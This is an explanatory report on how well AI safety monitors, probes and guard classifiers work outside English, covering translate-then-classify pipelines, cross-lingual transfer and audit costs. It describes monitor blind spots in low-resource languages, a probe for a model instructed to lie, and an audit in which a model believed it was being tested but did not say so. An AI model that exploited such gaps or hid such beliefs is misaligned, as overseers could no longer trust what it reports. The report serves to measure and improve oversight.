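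Suppose a state had two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A harmful request with the state (1.5, 0.5) gets a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. A harmless one with the state (0.2, 0.4) gets −1, or 27%, so a threshold of 50% separates the two.

What a probe detects depends on the labels used to train it. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a Llama model for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which the model refused to write. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scored the prompt 0.998, while one trained to predict harmful answers scored it 0.069. Both scores were correct, because the request was harmful but the model's answer was not. Most research on probes across languages concerns probes that detect harmful requests.

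### Choosing a layer where translations look alike

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, where a sentence and its translation have the most similar states. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each layer's U-Score is:

U-Score = average similarity of true translation pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

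The U-Score subtracts the similarity of mismatched pairs from that of true pairs because some layers may represent all sentences similarly. A layer with a similarity of 0.90 for true pairs and 0.85 for mismatched ones scores only 0.05, while a layer with 0.70 and 0.20 scores 0.50. Across 53 languages, layer 57 of 81 had the highest U-Score.

The researchers then trained a classifier called OmniGuard on the states from that layer. It is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They machine-translated 2,800 English prompts and trained it on 29 languages, including Swahili and Telugu, plus some artificial codes. They added 24 more languages for testing, including Amharic, Zulu and Lao.

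| Guard | Accuracy, high-resource languages | Accuracy, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88% | 86% |
| PolyGuard | 94% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% | 76% |
| WildGuard | 81% | 44% |

OmniGuard's accuracy drops by less than 3 points in low-resource languages, compared with 15 for PolyGuard. However, accuracy here seems to be mostly recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches. Another guard in the comparison scored close to 0% on nine of the 13 test sets and between 39% and 50% on the other four, as would a program that flagged almost nothing if the nine sets contained only harmful prompts. A program that flagged everything would score 100% on such sets. On the four sets that evidently include harmless text, OmniGuard was right 69% to 77% of the time, slightly behind PolyGuard on each.

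The choice of layer did help. On those four sets, layer 57 averaged 73%, while three other layers averaged between 59% and 68%. Like Anthropic's probe, OmniGuard takes very little compute to run. But as Verma and colleagues acknowledge, it may miss harm in a language the underlying model handles poorly.

### Lies about capital cities in five languages

Researchers can also use probes to look for deception. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained one to detect when Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, was giving a false answer about a capital city. Trained only on English lies, the probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. All four are high-resource languages, so the result is not evidence of how the probe would perform in low-resource languages such as Burmese or Amharic.

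The test was also easy because the lies and the honest answers came from different kinds of prompts. Nyoma got lies by asking the model to play a fiction game in which a false answer was true, and honest answers by asking plain questions. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the game instead of the lie. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the others, the AUROC stayed at 1.0. This rules out length as the explanation, but the probe could still have been detecting the game.

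In a separate test, Nyoma trained probes on one kind of game and tested them on another. The average AUROC was 0.87 when the models came from the same family and 0.82 when they did not. Both are well above chance, so the probes were detecting something that was not specific to one game. But the test did not also change the language, and the model lied only when instructed to. A model that deceives people without being instructed to might have different internal states.

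### Why easy negatives inflate scores

In a test, researchers call the harmless examples "negatives". Easy negatives look nothing like the harmful examples, while hard negatives share words or a subject with them. XSTest, a widely used English test, has 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts written to resemble them. In the invented scores below, a probe works well in English but poorly in language X.

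| Prompt | Harmful? | Score in English | Score in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a person? | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| How can I kill a Python process? | No | 20% | 60% |
| Give three tips for staying healthy | No | 5% | 5% |

A Python process is a running computer program. In X, the model has registered the word for "kill" but not what the user wants to kill. A test that compares the first prompt only with the health tips would not reveal this, because the probe ranks them correctly in both languages and has an AUROC of 1.0. If the test compares the first prompt with the second, the AUROC is still 1.0 in English but 0.5 in X, where the two scores are tied.

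Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran both kinds of test in September. The easy test compared a list of harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the hard test used the 450 XSTest prompts. They trained linear probes on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, using the English prompts, then applied the probes to machine translations of those prompts into nine languages. The table gives AUROC for English and seven of the nine languages, with the study's resource tiers.

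| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mandarin | High | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | Low | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
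| Amharic | Low | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In Amharic, the probe does little better than guessing on the hard test, but a developer who ran only the easy test would conclude that it works. Even a program that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.69 on the easy test and 0.53 on the hard one.

The high scores on the hard test are probably inflated. The prompts in the other languages were translations of the prompts the probe was trained on, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 examples almost individually. Tsatsos always tested on types of XSTest prompt that the probe hadn't seen, and got an English AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 with four other models.

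Some of the low scores may be due to translation. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese between the easy and hard tests. This is decent evidence that translation quality isn't the whole explanation. But back-translation can miss the errors that matter here. If "kill a process" is translated into Telugu as literal killing, it may well return to English as "kill", hiding the error. Telugu speakers would have to read the prompts to find such errors.

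The cause of the drop is also uncertain. Telugu needs about eight tokens per English word with Qwen's tokenizer, and Mandarin about one. Once the researchers accounted for token counts as well as translation quality, a language's resource tier no longer had a statistically significant effect. But token counts don't fully explain the drop, since Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic with Qwen and had a much smaller drop. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of resource tier from that of token count.

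### How much of the English signal remains in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) examined internal states directly in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each to fit local life and ways of speaking.

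For each language, the researchers subtracted the average state of harmless prompts from the average state of harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference, r_en, was present in the other language's difference, r_X:

retained share = (r_en · r_X) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

If r_en is (4, 0) and r_X is (0.2, 3), the retained share is 0.8/16, or 5%. The model separates harmful from harmless text in X quite well, but along a different direction than in English. A probe trained on English would therefore miss most of the difference, though one trained on X could work.

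The researchers reported this measure at layer 16 of three open models, which gives 12 combinations of model and language. For the direct translations, the retained share was between −7% and 9% in 11 of them, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The localised questions gave similar results to the direct translations, where the signal was already missing, so unfamiliar metaphors or local references can't be the main reason for the loss.

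A low retained share doesn't always mean a low AUROC. In Swahili, Oppong and colleagues found a share of about −1% in a Qwen2.5 model, while Balani and Panda's English probe scored 0.99 on the easy test with a model from the same series. The two teams used different prompts and layers, and a small difference between averages can be enough to rank prompts if the individual scores vary little. When Oppong and colleagues applied English-trained probes, harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi often got low scores, while Amharic ones got higher scores in some models and layers.

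### Retraining a probe on ten languages

Training the probe on more languages, the obvious remedy, did not improve average performance in a November study by Li and colleagues. They compared an English-only probe with one trained on ten languages, including Swahili, Tamil, Yoruba and Zulu, with 6,000 examples in each. Across four open models, the average AUROC fell from about 0.503 to 0.497. Of the 40 combinations of model and language, 19 improved and 21 got worse.

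The language test is weaker evidence against multilingual training than it seems. Its prompts mixed English with the other language, which differs from writing entirely in Yoruba. More importantly, the English-only probe scored between 0.47 and 0.58 even on the English items, so language can't explain its failure. Probes for harmful requests scored 0.95 to 1.00 elsewhere in the study. The problem may have been the test's labels, which came from Llama Guard 3, or the mixed prompts may have differed too much from the training data. Either way, adding languages didn't fix a probe that was already failing. This is little evidence about whether extra languages would help a probe that works in English, as they may have helped OmniGuard.

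### Why a high AUROC doesn't provide a threshold

Even a probe that ranks messages perfectly in a new language can miss all the harmful ones. In the two-number example, suppose that writing in language X shifts every state by (−1, 0), which lowers every total by 2. The harmful request's score drops from 82% to 38%, and the harmless one's from 27% to 5%. The harmful request still scores higher, so AUROC is unchanged, but a 50% threshold no longer flags it.

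A developer could correct a constant shift without labels by subtracting the average state of ordinary text in each language. If harmful and harmless messages shift by different amounts, the developer needs labelled examples to choose a new threshold.

Thresholds can fail even without a change of language. In October, Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it to OR-Bench, another English test set, where the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately there, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, so a shift in scores explains only part of the failure. At their default threshold, they flagged almost no ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The study did not compare languages, but a threshold that fails on a second English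 dataset is unlikely to work in Amharic.

Researchers disagree about how much a new threshold can fix. Aziz and colleagues, whose work Balani and Panda discuss, tested probes in 23 languages. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, even though the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Resetting the threshold with a few examples in each language recovered much of the loss, so Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still detected harm and only the threshold was wrong. Balani and Panda object that the harmless prompts in that test were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

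Both sides could be right about different languages. In Arabic, where the probe still ranks harmful requests above hard negatives, it may need only a new threshold. In Amharic, a new threshold could still separate harmful requests from health tips, but it would also block many requests about how to kill a computer process, because the probe can barely distinguish them from requests about how to kill someone.

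### Monitors that translate internal states into text

Anthropic already uses a probe as the first stage of its screening system, and it is also developing monitors that describe a model's internal states in words. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that this work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way.

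According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. They aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which Anthropic introduced in May. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an internal state into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Anthropic trains the pair together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to contain information about the state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

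This training needs no examples labelled as harmful, which could be an advantage in languages that have few. As with reasoning in English, a reviewer could read English descriptions without knowing the user's language, but they may not mention a local insult that the model didn't recognise. A description can also leave out a detail that matters for safety if it makes little difference to the reconstruction.

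One way to check would be to give the model the same conversation in English and Yoruba and compare the two descriptions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, or error rates by language for any of its internal-state monitors.

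## Two repairs: translating first and training on related languages

An operator whose monitor works in English but not in Amharic could pay Amharic speakers to label thousands of posts, then train a classifier on them. Doing this for a hundred languages is expensive, so developers look for repairs that reuse labels they already have. One is translate-then-classify, which translates each post into English and runs the English classifier on the result. Another is to train one classifier on a few languages with plenty of labeled data and rely on cross-lingual transfer to related ones.

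### How translate-then-classify works

1. Software detects which language a message is in.
2. If the language isn't English, a translation model turns the message into English.
3. An English classifier scores the translation.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the operator removes the original message, holds it back or sends it to a reviewer.

A mistake at any step carries over into the next. Even detecting the language is hard. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native speakers label lines of web text in 109 languages and tested eight popular detectors on them. No detector did well on every kind of text, and earlier tests had overestimated accuracy in many languages. For most low-resource languages, the detectors learn largely from religious texts, which are very different from angry comments. The researchers also dropped lines of fewer than ten characters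 because many were too short to identify, but plenty of abusive comments are that short.

The translator can remove harmful content that the monitor needs to detect. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), Meta's report on a translation system for 1,600 languages, distinguishes "deleted toxicity", where the translation is less toxic than the original, from "added toxicity", where it is more toxic. The report concentrates on added toxicity because people who use translations mind it more. For a monitor, deleted toxicity matters more because it means a missed threat.

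Slang is especially easy to lose in translation. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, language models tend to translate text into clean, formal prose, whatever the style of the original. That finding comes from translation out of English, but the same tendency when translating into English could turn a vicious insult into a polite complaint. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) found that showing the translator suitable examples preserved more of the toxic language, but toxicity that was implied or depended on context remained difficult to translate.

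### Translation against direct classification in 17 languages

The best evidence on whether translation helps comes from *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The paper compared English classifiers running on translations with public classifiers that read the original text. It used existing collections of toxic and harmless text in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people.

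Two groups of direct classifiers served as baselines. One group had been trained on data from the same source as the test, which is a big advantage. The other had been trained on different data, as is usual for an operator with no labels of its own. The table gives the AUROC of the best system of each kind in 12 of the languages.

| Language | Direct, trained on the same source | Direct, trained on other data | Translated into English |
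|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hebrew | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Tamil | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Translation beat the direct classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. However, in four of those 13 (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both systems scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Picking the best of several guessing programs should give slightly more than 0.5, so there may be a fault in the labels or the test data for these languages. The other nine wins were all in languages with at least 35 million documents in FineWeb-2, so they are weak evidence about languages like Burmese.

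The comparison is also slightly biased towards translation, because Bell and colleagues reported the best system of each kind and had far more combinations of translator and English classifier to choose from than direct classifiers. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation beat direct classifiers trained on the same source in only three of seven languages: Amharic, German and Turkish. The direct classifier was clearly better in Russian and slightly better in Spanish, and the two methods tied to two decimal places in French and Italian. An operator that already has good labels in a language therefore has no strong reason to translate.

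Amharic is the one clearly low-resource language where translation did very well, scoring 0.99. That is surprising for a small translation model, since a classifier trained on the same collection reached only 0.88. The score also contrasts with Perspective's 11% recall on human translations in Chala's audit, though a threshold set too high could explain the low recall. An operator should run a second Amharic test before relying on the 0.99.

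Bell and colleagues kept the classifiers the same and varied the translator to see what the gain depended on. Translation helped more in languages with more web text and when the translations were better. They warn that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages.

In low-resource languages, translating the text and then using an English classifier was more accurate than translating it and then using an AI judge, Llama 3.1 8B, in six of seven comparisons. This judge is a small model from 2024, so a current frontier model might well reverse the result, but it would cost much more.

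General language models sometimes refuse to translate abusive text. A refusal is a polite English sentence, so the classifier will score it as harmless unless the operator checks for refusals separately. Llama refused most often in Thai. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language, and in a manually checked sample, the retrained model translated every text the original had refused. The training also improved detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones.

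### When translation is worth it

Suppose an English classifier catches 95% of harmful messages when the translation keeps the harmful meaning and 10% when it doesn't. A direct multilingual classifier catches 60%. If q is the share of harmful messages whose meaning survives translation, then:

recall with translation = 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.85q

This is higher than 0.60 only if q is above 0.50/0.85, or about 59%.

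| Invented example: harmful meaning kept | Recall with translation | Recall of direct classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% | 60% |
| 59% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 44% | 60% |

The operator has to measure q on harmful messages. A translator that handles 90% of ordinary sentences might keep the meaning of only half the threats and insults, because these contain more slang. Results on general tests are still a reason for caution. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model's translation quality score fell from 91.0 in high-resource languages to 75.4 in African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. An operator's choice of translator could therefore decide whether translation helps at all.

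Better direct classifiers raise the break-even point. If the direct classifier caught 80%, translation would have to keep the meaning in about 82% of cases. Direct classifiers are improving. Meta's OmniTOX, which the *Omnilingual MT* report also describes, has an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the previous best system.

An operator can also run both systems and flag a message if either one flags it. At the break-even point, each system misses 40% of harmful messages. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% of harmful messages get past both, so recall rises to 84%. False positives also increase, and they double if the two systems wrongly flag equal numbers of messages with no overlap.

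### Cost, delay and privacy

A translator has to process every message, though almost all are harmless. At a tenth of a cent each, translating 10 million messages a day would cost $10,000 a day. The operator could save money by translating only the messages that a cheap direct classifier flags, but would then miss any harmful messages the classifier didn't flag.

Better translation can also take longer. *CoPiT* (2026) describes a method for Mongolian in its traditional script that translates in several stages and checks its output. The method produces better translations but takes about 1.9 seconds longer per text. A user waiting for a chatbot's answer would notice the delay, but it would rarely matter for a post on a social network.

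Translation also creates an English copy of each message. If the operator uses an outside translation service, private messages leave its systems. Even if the operator translates them itself, its employees can use the copies to read conversations they previously couldn't understand. This helps reviewers, but people who write to each other in Tigrinya may have good reasons to dislike it.

### X-Guard sends 132 languages through one translator

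Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a complete system of this kind, *X-Guard*. For its translator, they extended a model from about 50 languages to 132. A 3-billion-parameter English guard then writes a short assessment of the translation and labels it safe or unsafe.

The main test used 500 English texts written by a language model, along with Google translations of them into the other languages. In English, X-Guard caught 96% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe ones. In the other languages combined, it caught 65% and wrongly flagged 23%. Bad translation therefore hid harm and also created false alarms, which the simple break-even calculation leaves out.

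The next table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 92% |
| Hindi | 85% | 73% |
| German | 83% | 79% |
| Portuguese | 82% | 80% |
| Thai | 81% | 75% |
| Italian | 73% | 80% |
| Spanish | 71% | 81% |
| French | 70% | 87% |

French has far more text online than Hindi, so a language's resources can't explain these results. Llama Guard did well on the same French texts, which means Google's French translations had kept most of the meaning and X-Guard's own translator probably lost it. Extending that translator to more languages had made its Spanish translations worse on all three quality measures used. Upadhayay and Behzadan likewise trace low scores in several languages to translation failures, and suggest using specialised translators instead of one for everything.

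X-Guard's accuracy was 77% in Burmese, 72% in Swahili, 66% in Amharic, 58% in Hausa and 51% in Yiddish. A program that flagged everything would have scored about 55%. Real messages would probably be harder, because these texts were translated from English and contain little local slang. The developers acknowledge that X-Guard handles slang and culturally specific harm poorly, and call it a proof of concept.

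### CREST trains on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, avoid translating messages while the monitor is running. They work for Repello AI, a security company, and built their classifier on XLM-R, an older multilingual model that covers 100 languages. They chose the training languages as follows:

1. They machine-translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages.
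2. They ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged its internal states for each language, which gave one long list of numbers per language.
3. A clustering program sorted the languages into eight groups with similar lists.
4. They picked between one and three languages from each group, 13 in all, and fine-tuned XLM-R on translations of about 30,000 labelled English examples.

The groups only partly follow language families. Amharic is grouped with Swahili instead of its relatives Arabic and Hebrew, and Burmese is grouped with Chinese, Thai and Mongolian. Bansal and Mishra call all 13 training languages high-resource, but one of them is Swahili, because the African group has no language with abundant text.

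The table shows average F1 over six tests for languages that CREST was not trained on. The larger version has about 560 million parameters and the smaller one half as many.

| Main languages in the group | Trained on | Untrained language | F1, smaller | F1, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Spanish | Galician | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Germanic and Celtic | English, German | Afrikaans | 0.83 | 0.84 |
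| Germanic and Celtic | English, German | Icelandic | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Slavic and neighbours | Russian, Czech, Finnish | Slovenian | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| South Asian | Hindi, Tamil | Marathi | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| South Asian | Hindi, Tamil | Sinhala | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| East and South-East Asian | Chinese, Vietnamese | Thai | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Middle Eastern and Caucasian | Arabic | Georgian | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Middle Eastern and Caucasian | Arabic | Pashto | 0.81 | 0.84 |
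| African | Swahili | Hausa | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Filipino, Indonesian and Javanese | Filipino | Javanese | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The larger version scored 0.86 in English, German and Spanish, which it was trained on, and averaged 0.85 over the 11 languages it wasn't trained on, so it lost very little on these tests. The smaller version did worst in Thai, Icelandic and Hausa, and the larger one in Icelandic, Pashto and Hausa. One or two test languages per group are too few to tell which group is weakest. The African group has the least support, because one training language has to cover Amharic, Hausa, Oromo, Somali and others, and Hausa was the only untrained language from that group in the table.

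The scores are also less impressive than they look. Four of the six tests contain only harmful items, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, flagging everything would score 0.67. The larger version scored 0.78 on that test in English, 0.71 in Hausa and 0.69 in Thai. The smaller one scored 0.66 in Hausa and 0.62 in Thai, worse than flagging everything.

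All six tests were machine-translated too. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this and also report results on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of questions that are harmful in particular cultures. The larger version of CREST had an F1 of only 0.57, which corresponds to a recall of about 40% because every item in that test is harmful. WalledGuard, a guard that handles only English, scored 0.67, so the questions were evidently in English. CREST missed them because of their content, which transfer between languages can't fix.

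### Whether related languages transfer better

Bansal and Mishra tested their grouping by training separate classifiers on Hindi and on Chinese. On South Asian languages, the Hindi classifier had an average F1 of 0.86 and the Chinese one 0.83. On East and South-East Asian languages, the Chinese classifier scored 0.86 and the Hindi one 0.85. A related training language helped, but only slightly for the East and South-East Asian group. Training on both languages gave 0.88 and 0.87 on the two groups, so variety may matter about as much as similarity. They don't report a comparison with 13 languages picked at random, which would show how much the grouping adds.

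They also tested whether a low-resource language needs training data of its own. In Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese scored 0.85 and one trained on Hindi scored 0.84. In Sindhi, classifiers trained on Sindhi and on Hindi both scored 0.86. These results suggest that developers may be wasting money if they translate English examples into every small language. They don't show that examples originally written in Assamese would be a waste, because the Assamese training data was translated from English.

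No test compares CREST with X-Guard directly. CREST needs much less computing power, and its developers say it is more than ten times as fast as large guards. It could run on a phone, so messages wouldn't have to leave the device. X-Guard's advantage is that an operator can switch to a better translator without retraining the guard.

### What neither repair supplies

A perfect translation of the Amharic post "Clean the cockroaches" reads like advice on pest control. Nothing in it would lead an English classifier to flag it, or a classifier trained on translated English examples. Someone who knows what the words meant in Ethiopia's war has to label such posts, as DAIR's experts did. Translated data can't replace this knowledge, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that two guards advertised as covering 17 and 119 languages both rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data.

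The rules may also need local changes. CREST and X-Guard both apply categories of harm that developers wrote in English. Speakers of the language should help decide how to treat ambiguous words like "woyane", and UbuntuGuard's policies are an example of what local rules could look like.

An operator also has to check whether the repair worked, and automatic checks can fail in the languages where they are most needed, as HaloGuard's did in Amharic. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, its developers hold back up to 70% of the translated material in the lowest-resource languages for testing. That would measure how well the guard handles more translated English rather than text people write in those languages. Oppong and colleagues call for tests that go beyond translated benchmarks.

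### What a minimal audit costs

Suppose speakers of a language write 200 harmful messages and the monitor catches 160 of them, a recall of 80%. If the messages are like a random sample of real ones, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.055

True recall is then probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. The margin of error would be about 11 points with 50 messages and just under 3 with 800. Two hundred messages are enough to distinguish a monitor that works from one that misses half of all threats, but not 80% recall from 83%.

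The audit also needs harmless messages that resemble the harmful ones. With 200 of each, the work might look like this:

| Invented example | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 400 messages, five minutes each | 33 |
| Three people labelling each message, two minutes per label | 40 |
| Discussing disagreements | 20 |
| Total | 93 |

At $30 an hour, this costs about $2,800 per language, or $280,000 for a hundred languages. A large company can easily afford that. Finding labellers may be harder, and they shouldn't have to read abuse all day. At the DAIR experts' pace of 55 posts a week, each labeller would need more than seven weeks to finish.

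Testing both repairs on the same messages can show which is better. Suppose that, out of 200 harmful messages, translation catches 40 that the direct classifier misses, and the direct classifier catches 20 that translation misses. Translation's recall is then 10 points higher, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so translation is probably the better choice.

Two hundred harmless messages are too few to estimate the false positive rate in ordinary traffic. Even if the monitor flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 wrongly flagged messages in a million. To measure the rate, the operator can run the monitor on a much larger sample of real messages and have speakers of the language read only the ones it flags.

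The margin of error accounts only for chance. If two people wrote all the harmful messages, the test may reflect their vocabulary instead of the country's. The operator should choose the threshold using different messages from the ones it uses to measure recall, because otherwise recall would look too high. It also has to repeat the audit, especially in a crisis, when new insults can spread within weeks.

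### When a language fails the audit

Before seeing the results, the operator should decide what recall and false positive rate it requires, since the Frontier Model Forum's coverage tiers set no numerical thresholds. If the monitor falls short and neither repair helps enough, the operator can replace it with human reviewers, make it stricter or limit what it offers in that language.

Human review protects speakers best if the reviewers know the language and the place. But at 30 seconds a message, reading 200,000 messages a day would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. Two or three could read the 1% of posts that spread most widely. Speakers would still see harmful posts that reach fewer people, and their own popular posts might wait hours for approval. They would also have to accept that a stranger may read their private conversations with a chatbot.

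A stricter default blocks more legitimate messages. Suppose lowering the threshold raises recall from 50% to 80% and the false positive rate from 1% to 10%. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would have two blocked every day, instead of one every five days. People who argue against hate speech or report on it would probably have even more blocked. An operator can reduce these errors by being strict only about the worst harms, as HaloGuard's separate thresholds for each category allow. A strict threshold would make sense for instructions for building weapons, where one miss could be catastrophic, but much less sense for rude comments.

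Reducing the service means switching off the features that the monitor can't make safe. A chatbot could keep answering everyday questions in the language but decline ones about dangerous chemicals. A social network could stop recommending posts from strangers, which would slow the spread of incitement even if no classifier recognised it, but would also slow the spread of news and warnings. People who know English could switch to it and get the full service, so those who speak only the affected language would lose the most. Some of them might move to a competitor with no monitoring.

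Operators can also leave the service as it is, and without an audit they do so by default. Speakers then keep every feature and lose no more posts to a stricter filter, but they bear the risk of whatever the monitor misses. If the operator at least published the audit's results, local groups would know where to look for harm and could press for reviewers before a crisis.
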